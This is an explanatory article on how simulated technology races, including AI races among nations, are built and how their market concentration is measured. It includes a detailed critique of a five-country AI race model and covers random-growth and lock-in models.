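# Market concentration in simulated technology races among several nations or firms

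## What a simulated race contains and how its concentration is measured

Market concentration is the extent to which a few sellers hold most of a market. Some industries end up with two or three firms while others keep dozens, and economists have long used simulations to study why. Researchers now build similar models of artificial intelligence, in which nations compete as well as companies. In a simulated technology race, several contestants (nations, blocs or firms) invest in a technology, improve it at different speeds and divide a market according to how well they do. A run is one complete simulated race, from the starting positions to the end. The researcher repeats the race many times and counts how often it ends with one winner holding nearly everything, a few large players, or many survivors. How often each outcome occurs depends heavily on the rules the researcher writes.

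### The parts of a race model

The researcher first chooses the contestants and gives each a starting position, such as a level of technology, a budget or a share of sales, which can be unequal. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where language models run simulated companies, one market opens with five firms that have market shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent and different production costs.

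A progress rule turns effort into better technology. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), capability is a number F that runs from 0, an AI that can automate coding, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It advances according to

rate of progress = θe^(ρF) × (xK)^ε

where K is total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the fraction that goes into capability research. The exponent ε is one half, so four times the research computing power only doubles the pace. The first factor pulls the other way. It grows with F, until research at the top of the scale runs ten times as fast as at the bottom for the same computing power.

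An investment rule sets how much each contestant spends and on what. In the same model, each contestant divides all its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so faster capability research means fewer services to sell or less safety work. Some modellers use a rule of thumb, such as spending more when one's market share is small. Others have each contestant work out its most profitable choice, given what its rivals are likely to do.

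A market rule converts technology into sales. A simple one gives each contestant a market share equal to its returns divided by the total returns of all contestants, as in the five-country simulation in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024). An exit rule determines when a contestant gives up, and the time horizon determines when the simulation ends. The horizon can matter a good deal. At full speed, the capability index in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes about 15 months to reach one half and only about 3 more to reach 1, so a simulation that ended at month 15 would miss half of the increase.

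Modelers also choose the order of events within a period. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2026) models a market with at most two firms, where each period has four steps. First, each firm's technology randomly improves or stays the same. The firms then collect profits, which rise with a firm's own technology and fall with its rival's. Next, if there is room in the market, newcomers decide whether to pay the cost of entry. Finally, every active firm either pays a fixed cost to continue or leaves permanently. Firms therefore see this period's technology changes before deciding whether to pay to continue.

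### Why researchers simulate

Researchers can sometimes solve a model with two contestants without simulating it. The usual solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each contestant responds only to the current state of the race and none could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Abbring and colleagues compute one for their two-firm market in 10.2 seconds on a single processor core.

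More contestants make this much harder. A solution must specify what each contestant does in every possible state, and a state lists every contestant's position. If each can be at any of ten technology levels, two contestants produce 100 states, five produce 100,000 and ten produce 10 billion. There may also be several equilibria, so even a full solution can leave open which outcome to expect. Abbring and colleagues point to both problems in the framework that the economists Ericson and Pakes introduced in 1995, which allows three or more firms and lets them choose how much to invest.

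Economists can simplify models of markets with many players by having each player treat its rivals as a constant long-run average instead of tracking them individually. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2010) derives conditions under which this method gives nearly the right answer. These conditions amount to decreasing returns from being large, and they also imply a fragmented market, where every firm's share is small. The method is therefore poorly suited to studying dominance, since it is reliable mainly where no contestant becomes dominant.

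Simulation avoids the problem because a run passes only through the states that come up. The researcher can easily add a sixth contestant, a lucky breakthrough or a bankruptcy. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) recommends simulation on similar grounds for markets of competing AI agents, and includes market share and concentration among the things to observe. The drawback is that contestants in a simulation often follow a fixed rule whether or not it serves them. If a simulated government keeps pouring money into a hopeless race, the final market shares partly reflect a rule that a real government might abandon.

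### Milestones, capability and market share

Winning a technology race can mean reaching some milestone first, having the most capable technology today, or holding most of the market. A contestant can achieve one of these without the others, so a model of one does not necessarily model the others.

A RAND model is about the race to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any task people can do). Its contestants choose whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks. To estimate sales five years after AGI arrives, a model needs assumptions about how quickly rivals follow and what customers do in the meantime, as well as the arrival date.

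Capability compares rivals at a given moment, and the leader can change often. According to MeriTalk's account of Stanford's AI Index, American and Chinese models had traded the top position several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 the best American model was ahead by 2.7 percent. Computing power was split far less evenly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* put the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used to train and run AI, at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. These figures measure model performance and computing power, not shares of sales.

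The effect of a capability lead on market share depends on the market rule, which converts product quality into shares. Suppose one contestant's product is 10 percent better than its only rival's. If customers divide in proportion to quality, the shares are 52 and 48 percent. If most customers want the best product on offer, so that shares are proportional to the tenth power of quality, the same 10 percent lead produces shares of 72 and 28 percent.

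*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on competition between two AI-building blocs, separates the quality of AI systems from their deployment, meaning how much productive work they do across the economy. It also distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary lead, from a regime in which feedback keeps widening the gap. A companion post with the same title uses the Chinese developer DeepSeek to illustrate that efficiency gains can close a gap in capability while leaving the gaps in deployment and infrastructure open.

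### Three measures of concentration

The k-firm concentration ratio is the simplest measure of how unequal the simulated market shares are. It is the sum of the k largest shares. If four contestants hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the two-firm ratio is 70 percent.

The Herfindahl index, or HHI, uses all the shares. It is the sum of their squares:

HHI = 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

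Squaring gives large contestants extra weight, so the one with 40 percent of the market supplies more than half of this total. With shares in percent, the same market scores 3,000, and a monopoly would score the maximum of 10,000.

An HHI of 0.30 means little to most readers, so researchers often convert it to an effective number of contestants by dividing 1 by the HHI. The result here is 3.3, meaning the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal sellers. In the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, ten equal sellers give an HHI of 1,000 points, or 0.10 on the scale used here, so the effective number is ten.

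| Market shares (percent) | Two-firm ratio | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 each for five contestants | 40% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 70% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 60, and 10 each for four others | 70% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 70, and 1 each for thirty others | 71% | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 50, 50 | 100% | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The two markets with a ratio of 70 percent are quite different, and only the HHI distinguishes them. But the HHI can also hide differences, because an effective number of two can mean either two equal rivals or one very large competitor and thirty small ones. The largest share is therefore also needed to tell a single-winner outcome from a few-player outcome.

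The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. These labels don't work well for simulated races, because a race with few contestants scores above 1,800 even when their shares are equal. Five contestants score at least 2,000, and two blocs score at least 5,000. It is more useful to compare a score with the score at the start of the run, or with the lowest possible score for that number of contestants.

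Measured concentration also depends on the quantity used to calculate shares. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses tokens, the word fragments that language models process, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. By this measure, the effective number of developers rose by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and tokens are not revenue, so concentration over the same period could look different if measured by the companies' total revenue.

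Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, measured concentration by counting publicly reported business ties such as investments, partnerships and supply deals. Among 3,677 companies they found an HHI of 0.020, equivalent to 51 equal companies, and they expect revenue shares to look more concentrated. They also tracked the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one company has everything. The Gini and the effective number of companies both trended upward between December 2022 and June 2026. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. The rising Gini is consistent with that conclusion, but a rising effective number means a falling HHI, which indicates lower concentration.

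The Gini is especially awkward for races that contestants can leave. Suppose four contestants hold 48, 48, 2 and 2 percent of the market. If the two small ones leave and the other two split the market evenly, the Gini drops from 0.46 to zero, as though the market had become fairer. The HHI rises from 0.46 to 0.50, which is closer to what most people mean by concentration.

### Running the race many times

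A single run says little when chance plays a part, because an early stroke of luck may have settled it. Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by repetition:

1. Fix the rules and the starting positions.
2. Draw the random elements.
3. Play the race, period by period, to the time horizon.
4. Compute the final market shares and the HHI of that run, and store them.
5. Return to step 2 with fresh draws, usually hundreds or thousands of times.
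6. Study the spread of the stored results.

The random elements can be events inside a run, such as an early breakthrough, or parameters, the fixed numbers that set how strongly one thing in the model affects another. Sytsma varies parameters across wide ranges because nobody knows their true values and any single estimate could be disputed, though choosing those ranges is a separate problem.

Running the simulation more times reduces the random error in the estimated frequencies. If a monopoly emerges with probability one half, the standard error of its estimated frequency is about 16 percentage points with ten runs and about 1.6 with a thousand. More runs don't correct a badly chosen rule, though, so a model that makes exit impossible will produce no exits however many times it is run.

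Step 4 comes before any averaging because averaging the shares first can hide concentration. If five equal contestants each win a fifth of the runs, and the winner always takes the whole market, every run ends in monopoly, with an HHI of 1. But each contestant's average share across the runs is 20 percent. A researcher who computes the HHI from those averages gets 0.20, an effective number of five, and wrongly reports a perfectly equal market.

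There is an exact formula for the size of the mistake:

average HHI of the runs = HHI of the average shares + sum of the variances of the shares

where each variance measures how much one contestant's share differs from run to run. In the example each variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, five of them make 0.80, and 0.20 + 0.80 = 1. The two methods agree only if every contestant ends with the same share in every run. The error is therefore largest in the races where luck picks the winner.

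Average shares are useful to a government that wants to know its own prospects, which in the example are 20 percent. To measure the shape of the market, a researcher can sort the contestants by size within each run, then average the largest share across runs, the second largest, and so on. In the example, the largest share averages 100 percent and the other four average zero.

Averaging the HHI itself can also mislead, though less severely. Suppose half the runs end in monopoly and half with five equal contestants. The average HHI is 0.60, which corresponds to 1.7 equal contestants, and the average of the effective numbers is 3, but no run resembles either. Reporting the fraction of runs that ended each way is better.

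## What counts as dominating: a five-country AI race examined

In September 2024 Richard Murdoch Montgomery published *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race*, which simulates the USA, China, India, Germany and Russia competing to develop AI. Montgomery ran the simulation ten times and concluded that the race tends towards oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, with the USA and China usually dominating. The model is small and the paper prints its full Python code, so a reader can trace each result to the rule that produced it. The conclusion depends heavily on how the model defines domination and on the month the simulation stops.

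### The rules of the race

Each country has a development level, p, and an investment level, q. The USA and China both start with development of 1.0 and investment of 0.6. Germany starts at 0.8 and 0.5, India at 0.7 and 0.4, and Russia at 0.6 and 0.3. The paper gives no source for these values.

Every month a country earns a return and pays a cost:

R = p × e^(1−q) × 10,000, capped at 10^9

C = p × e^q × 10

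A country's profit is its return, R, minus its cost, C, and its market share, M, is its part of the five countries' total returns. Higher investment, q, raises the cost and lowers the current return, because q has a minus sign in the formula for R. This contradicts the paper's description of returns as growing with investment. The formula still makes sense if a country that puts more into research has less left to sell.

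Investment pays off through growth. In an ordinary month, development changes according to

next month's p = p × (1 + 0.1M + 0.05q)

At a market share of 22 percent, a country that invests 0.6 grows by 5.2 percent a month, and one that invests 2 grows by 12.2 percent. The heavier investor's return starts at only a quarter of the other's and takes about 22 months to catch up.

The 0.1M term creates positive feedback because it makes larger countries grow faster. A share of 25 percent instead of 10 adds 1.5 percentage points to monthly growth. If two countries kept those shares for eight years and both invested 2, the larger one's lead in development would widen by a factor of about 3.6.

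Each country's investment changes at random each month, within limits that depend on its market share. A country with less than 10 percent of the market adds between 0.1 and 0.3 to its investment. One with 10 to 30 percent adds between 0 and 0.2, and one with more than 30 percent raises or lowers its investment by at most 0.1. The code keeps investment between 0 and 2. All five countries start with shares between 18 and 22 percent, so each adds 0.1 a month on average and typically reaches the limit of 2 within a year and a half. These monthly changes are the only random element that affects the results. The paper's introduction lists technological breakthroughs among the model's elements, but the code has no breakthrough event.

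Different rules apply once a country's return passes 900 million. That country sets its investment to 2 and grows by 20 percent a month. While any country still in the race is above 900 million, those below 700 million also set their investment to 2 and grow by 10 percent. A country that reaches the cap of 10^9 has "dominated", and the code freezes it there. A country losing more than 1,000 in a month has a 10 percent chance of dropping out. Each run has 120 monthly rounds.

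### Ten runs and a ranking

| Country | Starting development | Runs in which it dominated | Range of final returns (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 1.0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| China | 1.0 | 9 | 293–1,000 |
| Germany | 0.8 | 7 | 837–1,000 |
| India | 0.7 | 0 | 277–638 |
| Russia | 0.6 | 0 | 182–356 |

Montgomery concludes from these results that a few countries, mainly the USA and China, dominate while the rest struggle to catch up, and considers Germany a surprise contender. The paper also lists as a finding the risk that countries facing insurmountable leads drop out entirely.

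The ranking in the table follows the starting levels of development that Montgomery assigned, because the growth rules treat every country alike and so mostly preserve the initial order. Montgomery also credits the USA with "a slight edge" over China, but the two start with the same values and follow the same rules, so the edge comes from one run in which China was unlucky.

Whether the five countries should start level is debatable. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the USA, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. Equal development is a fair simplification because the best American and Chinese models perform almost equally well, but equal investment is much harder to defend, at least for private money. Montgomery suggests better national data as a next step.

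### A finishing line with room for everyone

Each country's return is calculated from its own development and investment, without reference to its rivals, and has its own cap. A country can therefore reach a return of 10^9 without capturing "almost all of the market returns", which is how the paper interprets that figure. In run 3, the USA, China and Germany all finished at 10^9, while India had 638 million and Russia 275 million. The five returns add up to 3.9 billion, so each of the three "dominant" countries had about a quarter.

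This is domination by threshold, and any number of contestants can achieve it. Fewer can achieve domination by share, because shares must add up to 100 percent. Only one contestant can hold more than half of a market, and at most two can hold more than 40 percent each.

The difference between the two ideas causes an error in the program's output, which ends by giving the number of "Simulations without Domination" as −16. The code subtracts the total number of dominations (10 + 9 + 7 = 26) from the number of runs (10). Montgomery noticed the problem, called it a small bug and gave the correct answer as zero. The subtraction would have worked if no run could have more than one dominant country, which is how most people would understand domination.

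Competition law offers a useful comparison, although it deals with firms rather than countries. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) define dominance as the power to act, to an appreciable extent, independently of competitors and customers. A sustained market share of 50 percent or more is normally evidence of dominance. Dominance is generally unlikely below 40 percent, but possible if, for example, customers depend on the firm. Several firms can be dominant together, but only if there are links between them or they tacitly coordinate, and Montgomery's countries do not coordinate.

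The paper reports no final market shares. Applying its own share formula to the printed returns gives these results for the start and for three of the ten runs:

| | USA | China | Germany | India | Russia | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22% | 22% | 19% | 19% | 18% | 5.0 |
| Run 1 | 30% | 30% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 3.9 |
| Run 3 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 16% | 7% | 4.4 |
| Run 4 | 32% | 9% | 32% | 17% | 10% | 4.0 |

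Across the ten runs, the final effective number of contestants ranges from 3.9 in run 1, the most concentrated, to 4.4 in run 3, the least. The largest share in any run is 32 percent. By the Commission's rule of thumb, none of the 26 dominations would be likely to count as dominance.

Montgomery is right that the market becomes more concentrated. The three largest countries start with 63 percent of all returns and finish with 77 to 86 percent. But with only five sellers, the market is an oligopoly from the first month. The runs show a moderate shift towards the leaders, with all five countries still selling.

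### How rivals affect one another

Rivals do have some influence in this model, through three indirect channels, and one of them helps the countries that are behind.

A rival's growth reduces a country's market share and therefore its growth bonus. This ordinary competition is weak, because losing ten points of market share lowers a country's monthly growth rate by only one percentage point.

The paper's equation includes every country in the total used to calculate shares, but the code removes any country that reaches the cap, which makes the others grow faster. At the end of run 2, the USA, China and Germany were all at the cap. India's return of 483 million was 13 percent of the five-country total but 58 percent of the total for India and Russia. Counting only those two raises India's growth at full investment from about 11 percent a month to about 16 percent.

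Through the remaining channel, a rival's success can lower a country's return. Suppose a country has a return of 600 million and invests 1.5. When a rival passes 900 million, the country must raise its investment to 2, and its return falls to about 400 million the next month even though its development has grown by 10 percent. Something like this may explain run 4, where China finished with 293 million while Germany reached the cap, but the printed results don't include the investment levels needed to check. In any case, China would have lost the money because of a spending rule, not because customers moved to the rival.

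### The month in which the race stops

Because every country is moving towards the threshold, the result depends heavily on when the simulation stops. A country investing at the limit needs development of about 272,000 to reach the cap. Starting from 1.0 and growing by 12 percent a month, it would reach that level in about 110 months. The simulation stops at month 120, just after the leaders tend to reach the cap.

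If the simulation had stopped after 60 months, no country would have dominated. Growth at 12 percent over that period would give the USA a return of about 3 million, a third of 1 percent of the cap. A comment in the code records that Montgomery raised the number of rounds from 60 to 120, and other comments record increases in the return formula and the growth rates. The text still describes the results as covering the next five years and refers to the world of 2028, but 120 months from September 2024 ends in 2034.

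If the simulation had run until about month 138, all five countries would have reached the cap and dominated in all ten runs. A country at the investment limit grows by at least 10 percent a month under every rule in the code. At that pace, Germany would have needed at most two more months in each of its three failures. China would have needed 13 in its one failure, India 5 to 14, and Russia 11 to 18. Once all five had reached the cap, the program would have crashed, because it computes the highest return among the countries still racing and none would have been left.

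| Stopping date | Countries that have dominated |
|---|---|
| Month 60 | None |
| Month 120 | Two in four runs, three in six runs |
| About month 138 | All five in every run |

The same rules can therefore support the conclusion that no country dominates, that a few do or that all do. The paper's finding that catching up is difficult has the same weakness, because India and Russia are behind on the last day but both are on course to meet the paper's own definition of success.

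Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) distinguish errors from artefacts in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*. An error is a mismatch between what a developer thinks the model is and what it is. An artefact is an important result caused by an assumption that the developer included only to make the model work and wrongly believed to be harmless. They add that nobody can call code erroneous without knowing what its author intended. The AI race paper says what its model was meant to do, so the −16 and the mismatch between five years and 120 months are errors. The number of dominant countries looks more like an artefact. The code computes it correctly, but it results from the cap and the stopping date, and the paper presents it as a tendency of AI races.

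### Why no country ever drops out

The exit rule applies only to a country that is losing money. Below the cap, return divided by cost is

R / C = 1,000 × e^(1−2q)

which falls below 1 only when q is greater than about 3.95. The code never lets q exceed 2. At that limit, a country's return is still about 50 times its cost. Countries at the cap are safe too, since their costs are in the tens of millions against a return of a billion. So no run of this code can ever include an exit, and the risk of dropping out that the paper lists among its findings cannot have come from the simulation.

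The limit of 2 appears only in the code, so investment in the paper's equations can keep rising. At an average increase of 0.1 a month, it would pass 3.95 after about three years, and countries would then begin to make losses and leave. Rebuilding the model from the equations alone would produce a different race from the one Montgomery ran, probably with fewer survivors.

### What ten runs can establish

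China dominated in nine of ten runs, which the paper reports as 90 percent. With only ten runs, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true probability under these rules extends from about 55 percent to 99.7 percent. If the true probability were 55 percent, China would dominate in nine or more of ten runs about 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 99.7 percent, nine or fewer would be about equally rare.

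This method is cautious, and others give somewhat narrower ranges. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson interval as one of two alternatives for small samples. Here the Wilson interval runs from about 60 to 98 percent, which is still very wide.

The first method gives an interval of 35 to 93 percent for Germany, which dominated in seven runs, and 69 to 100 percent for the USA, which dominated in all ten. The intervals overlap too much for the counts alone to establish the order of the three countries. India and Russia never dominated, but either could have a probability of dominating as high as 31 percent. This is plausible for India, which fell only about five months short of dominating in run 3.

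Lee, Filatova and colleagues (2015), in *The Complexities of Agent-Based Modeling Output Analysis*, report that published simulations often use too few runs or a number chosen for convenience, and that 100 or fewer is common. One remedy they describe is to add runs until the results settle. To check this, the researcher divides the standard deviation of an outcome by its average and repeats the calculation with larger and larger sets of runs. In their example, the ratio is 0.42 with ten runs, 0.28 with 500 and 0.21 with 1,000. It stays at that level with more runs, so 1,000 are enough.

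An ordinary laptop can run Montgomery's model thousands of times. If China dominated in 900 runs out of 1,000, the interval would narrow to roughly 88 to 92 percent. That would be a good estimate of how often this code puts China at the cap by month 120, but the choice of cap and date would be as open to dispute as before.

### What the model illustrates, and what a fixed market would change

The model is a reasonable picture of a race to become good enough, in which several countries improve at similar rates, a head start brings earlier arrival, and a small bonus for size spreads out the arrival dates. That may be the race that matters for some countries. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that AI competition is two races. The USA and China are competing to be first, while other countries can get AI that is sufficient for their strategic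 needs without building the most advanced models themselves. On that view, a threshold open to all suits Germany, India and Russia quite well but is a poor fit for the USA and China, the two countries at the centre of Montgomery's conclusion.

A contest for dominance needs a market in which one contestant's gain is another's loss. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, six AI models competed for 100 steps before a strong seventh, Qwen3, entered. Its entry reduced the shares of the middle and lower-ranked models until they were almost indistinguishable. By contrast, under Montgomery's return formula, a sixth country could enter and reach the cap without taking any sales from the other five.

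The smallest repair would be to hold the whole market at 10^9 a month and divide it using the existing share formula. The final returns in run 3 would then be 256 million each for the USA, China and Germany, 163 million for India and 70 million for Russia. A country could reach 10^9 only if the other four sold nothing, so the old threshold would match the paper's description of it.

Dividing a fixed total leaves the shares at that moment unchanged, but it would affect later growth. Leaders would no longer stop at an individual cap, so they would keep benefiting from the growth bonus for size. That would push towards greater concentration, though perhaps not to a single winner, because countries with more than 30 percent of the market let their investment drift, and their growth slows whenever it drifts down. The revised model would have to be run to find out which effect is stronger.

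The exit rule would also start to matter in a fixed market, because costs would keep rising while total returns stayed the same. In the original model both rise with development, so growth never makes a country unprofitable. The five countries' combined costs are below 100 million a month at month 120, but growing at 12 percent, they would exceed the value of the entire market roughly two years later. With every country investing at the limit, cost and market share would both be proportional to development, so all five would start losing money at about the same time.

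Each country, leading or trailing, would then have the same 10 percent chance of leaving every month. Each departure would shift sales to the remaining countries and might make them profitable again for a while. The number of countries would fall, as in a few-player outcome, but which ones stayed would be random. A real government could also, for example, cut its spending or leave before the losses arrived, and a model can include such options only if its contestants choose when to give up.

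## Random growth and the advantage of being large

Luck alone can concentrate a market, even if every contestant is equally capable and none leaves. The French economist Robert Gibrat proposed the standard model in 1931. Under Gibrat's law, a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size, so a firm with a thousand customers and one with a million draw next year's growth rate from the same distribution.

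### How luck accumulates

A year of growth multiplies a firm's size by a random factor, which adds a random amount to the logarithm of its size. Call the standard deviation of that yearly amount σ. If each year's luck is independent of the last, the variances add up. So among firms that start equal,

variance of log size after t years = σ²t

The sum of many independent random amounts is close to a normal distribution, so the firms' sizes approach a lognormal distribution, meaning one whose logarithm is normal. In such a distribution, the average squared size is exp(σ²t) times the square of the average size. Squaring and adding the market shares of N firms then gives

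HHI ≈ N × (average squared size) / (N × average size)² = exp(σ²t) / N

The average growth rate cancels out because it lifts every firm alike. With 50 equal firms and a σ of 0.16, a firm grows up to about 16 percent faster or slower than average in a typical year. After 50 years, σ²t is 1.28, exp(1.28) is 3.6 and the HHI is 3.6/50, or about 0.07. The effective number of firms has fallen from 50 to about 14, even though no firm was ever better than another. Doubling σ would produce the same result in a quarter of the time.

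Good and bad years don't cancel out, because a firm that has grown by luck to twice its rivals' size faces the same odds next year as they do. It is as likely to extend its lead as to lose some of it.

The formula fails when firm sizes vary too widely for the number of firms. It uses the average squared size in an unlimited population, where a few extraordinarily lucky giants contribute much of the total, but a market of 50 firms usually has none. The formula is already somewhat off at year 50, when the average HHI across many runs would be nearer 0.06, and by year 153 it gives an impossible HHI above 1. As a rough rule, it is reliable only while exp(σ²t) is well below the square root of N. With this σ, the two become equal after about 76 years for 50 firms but only 31 for five, so a race among a handful of nations usually needs a simulation.

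The economist F. M. Scherer simulated random growth in an industry of 50 firms. Tremblay and Tremblay (2012), in *Market Structure, Industry Concentration, and Barriers to Entry*, report the version that Scherer published with David Ross in 1990. Each firm starts with 2 percent of the market. In every period, its growth rate is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 16 percent. The four-firm concentration ratio starts at 8 percent and averages 54.7 percent by period 140. Scherer and Ross consider a market an oligopoly once this ratio reaches 40 percent, so random differences in growth were enough to turn 50 equal firms into an oligopoly.

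Their result also shows how far off the formula can be. These growth rates correspond to a σ of about 0.15, and the formula then gives an HHI of 0.47 at period 140. An HHI cannot exceed the largest market share, so the largest firm would need at least 47 percent of the market on average, leaving less than 8 percent for the next three combined. But in a typical lognormal sample with this spread, the largest firm is only about twice the size of the second.

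### Is it really luck?

Tremblay and Tremblay doubt that luck is the main cause of concentration. They cite a comparison of six countries, in all of which the markets for cigarettes, refrigerators and batteries tended to be concentrated and those for shoes, paints and weaving unconcentrated. Luck could produce that pattern only if growth were consistently more erratic in some industries than in others.

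McCloughan (1995), in *Simulation of Concentration Development from Modified Gibrat Growth-Entry-Exit Processes*, tested what else might affect concentration by simulating 280 industries with growth, entry and exit based on observed facts. Systematic differences in firms' growth had the largest effect, and entry and exit had a much smaller one. Such differences could come from innovation, which is the source of unequal growth in Nelson and Winter's *Forces Generating and Limiting Concentration under Schumpeterian Competition* (1978).

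Growth that looks random may also hide differences in ability. *Systematic Differences* (2017) argues that a mature industry can follow Gibrat's law because the weaker firms have already left, while in a young industry the fitter firms visibly grow faster. A technology race is more like the young industry, so Gibrat's law is most useful as a baseline for the concentration that would appear even if the contestants were equally good.

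### When customers attract customers

Under Gibrat's law, large firms have no advantage in their growth rate. An urn model can give them one. Customers arrive one at a time, and each picks contestant i with probability

k_i^γ / (k_1^γ + k_2^γ + … + k_N^γ)

where k_i is the number of customers contestant i already has and γ is the strength of the feedback. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, give two reasons why earlier customers might attract later ones. More electric cars lead to more charging stations, which make electric cars more attractive, and past revenue pays for faster development and lower prices. In AI, deployment could improve capability in a similar way.

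Suppose one contestant has 60 customers and its only rival has 40. The outcome depends on whether the leader's chance of getting the next customer is above or below its current 60 percent share.

| γ | Leader's chance of the next customer | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Equal shares |
| 1 | 60% | Lasting but unpredictable shares |
| 2 | 69% | A single winner |

When γ is above 1, the leader's share tends to rise, which improves its chances further. To see why this ends in monopoly, imagine that each contestant gains customers independently and that one with k customers waits 1/k^γ on average for the next. The order of arrivals then has the same probabilities as in the urn. With γ = 2, a contestant's average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which never add up to more than about 1.6, so it gains an unlimited number of customers in a finite time. When the first contestant does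 this, its rivals are left with only the customers they have by then, and their shares shrink to zero. With γ = 1, the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so no contestant can shut out the others in this way.

Early luck decides the winner, but it matters much less if the market is already large at the start. Gottfried and Grosskinsky review a formula for two contestants that becomes accurate as the starting market grows. With γ = 2, a contestant that starts with 51 of 100 customers wins roughly 64 percent of the time. One that starts with the same share of a larger market, 5,100 of 10,000 customers, wins more than 99.9 percent of the time.

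When γ is below 1, the contestants all end up with equal shares wherever they start, but this can take an extremely long time. For γ between one half and 1, the gaps between shares shrink in proportion to n^(γ−1), where n is the number of customers who have arrived. At γ = 0.9, halving a gap takes about a thousand times as many customers. Most simulations would stop long before that and show what looks like a lasting lead. Small gaps widen just as slowly when γ is 1.1, so the two cases can look alike in a short simulation, even though one leads to equality and the other to monopoly.

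**γ equal to 1.** Each new customer changes the shares less than the one before, so the shares settle, but at levels that differ from run to run. If five contestants start with one customer each, every possible division of the market is equally likely in the long run. Each contestant's share then has an average of 1/5 and a variance of 2/75. The expected HHI is the HHI of the average shares plus the five variances:

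0.20 + 5 × 2/75 = 1/3

Sorted by size, the shares average about 46, 26, 16, 9 and 4 percent. If the five firms start with ten customers each, the expected HHI is only 0.22, because each early new customer changes the shares less.

This case resembles Gibrat's law because a contestant's expected growth rate doesn't depend on its size in either model. But luck affects large contestants less in the urn, where it averages out over many separate customers. Under Gibrat's law, a single random draw determines the growth of the whole firm, however large it is, so shares never settle and concentration tends to keep rising.

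The value of γ matters even more when contestants differ in quality. Suppose one of two contestants is 10 percent better, and each customer's choice depends on quality multiplied by k^γ. The better contestant's long-run share is 55 percent at γ = 0.5 and 72 percent at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1 it eventually takes the whole market. The worse contestant can win everything only if γ is above 1 and it is lucky early on.

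Gottfried and Grosskinsky point out that the strength of the feedback is barely measurable in real markets. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) repeats a common view that older industries were more prone to negative feedback and that information markets typically have positive feedback. This view suggests a direction for γ but doesn't give its value.

### Arthur's account of lock-in

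The economist W. Brian Arthur made the best-known argument that a worse technology can win. His paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models two technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adds the benefit of earlier adoptions to this preference, chooses the technology with the higher total and keeps it.

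At first everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each adopter, as if by the toss of a coin. Suppose a lead of ten is enough to outweigh anyone's preference. Once A is ten ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so the market is locked in and A's lead can only grow. Lock-in here takes 100 adopters on average. A might then be ahead by only 55 to 45, but after 1,000 adopters the split would be 955 to 45.

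A technology can lose the market even if most adopters naturally prefer it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement of the model, gives a formula for the odds. If 55 percent of adopters naturally prefer technology A, its rival B has a 12 percent chance of taking the market.

Arthur concludes that the winner is hard to predict, hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes or subsidies, and not necessarily the best technology. In one of his examples, all adopters are alike. The first gets a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and is the better choice for a market of more than 30 adopters. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no one ever adopts B.

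### What the critics dispute

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, accept that early events can have lasting effects, but dispute that markets often get stuck with a technology that people know, or could have known, to be worse. In Arthur's example, adopters who know all the payoffs and expect a large market could choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A is bad luck that no one could have avoided.

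Well-informed adopters can still settle on A, because if each expects the others to choose A, joining them is better than using B alone. Arthur finds that rational expectations about others' choices can make lock-in worse.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that owners can prevent bad lock-in by paying people to adopt early. They calculate that, with 100 adopters expected, a monopoly owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on these payments and an owner of B up to 2,090, so B's owner could outbid A's. Arthur rules this out by assuming that nobody can set the technologies' prices, which suits an open standard better than a company's product.

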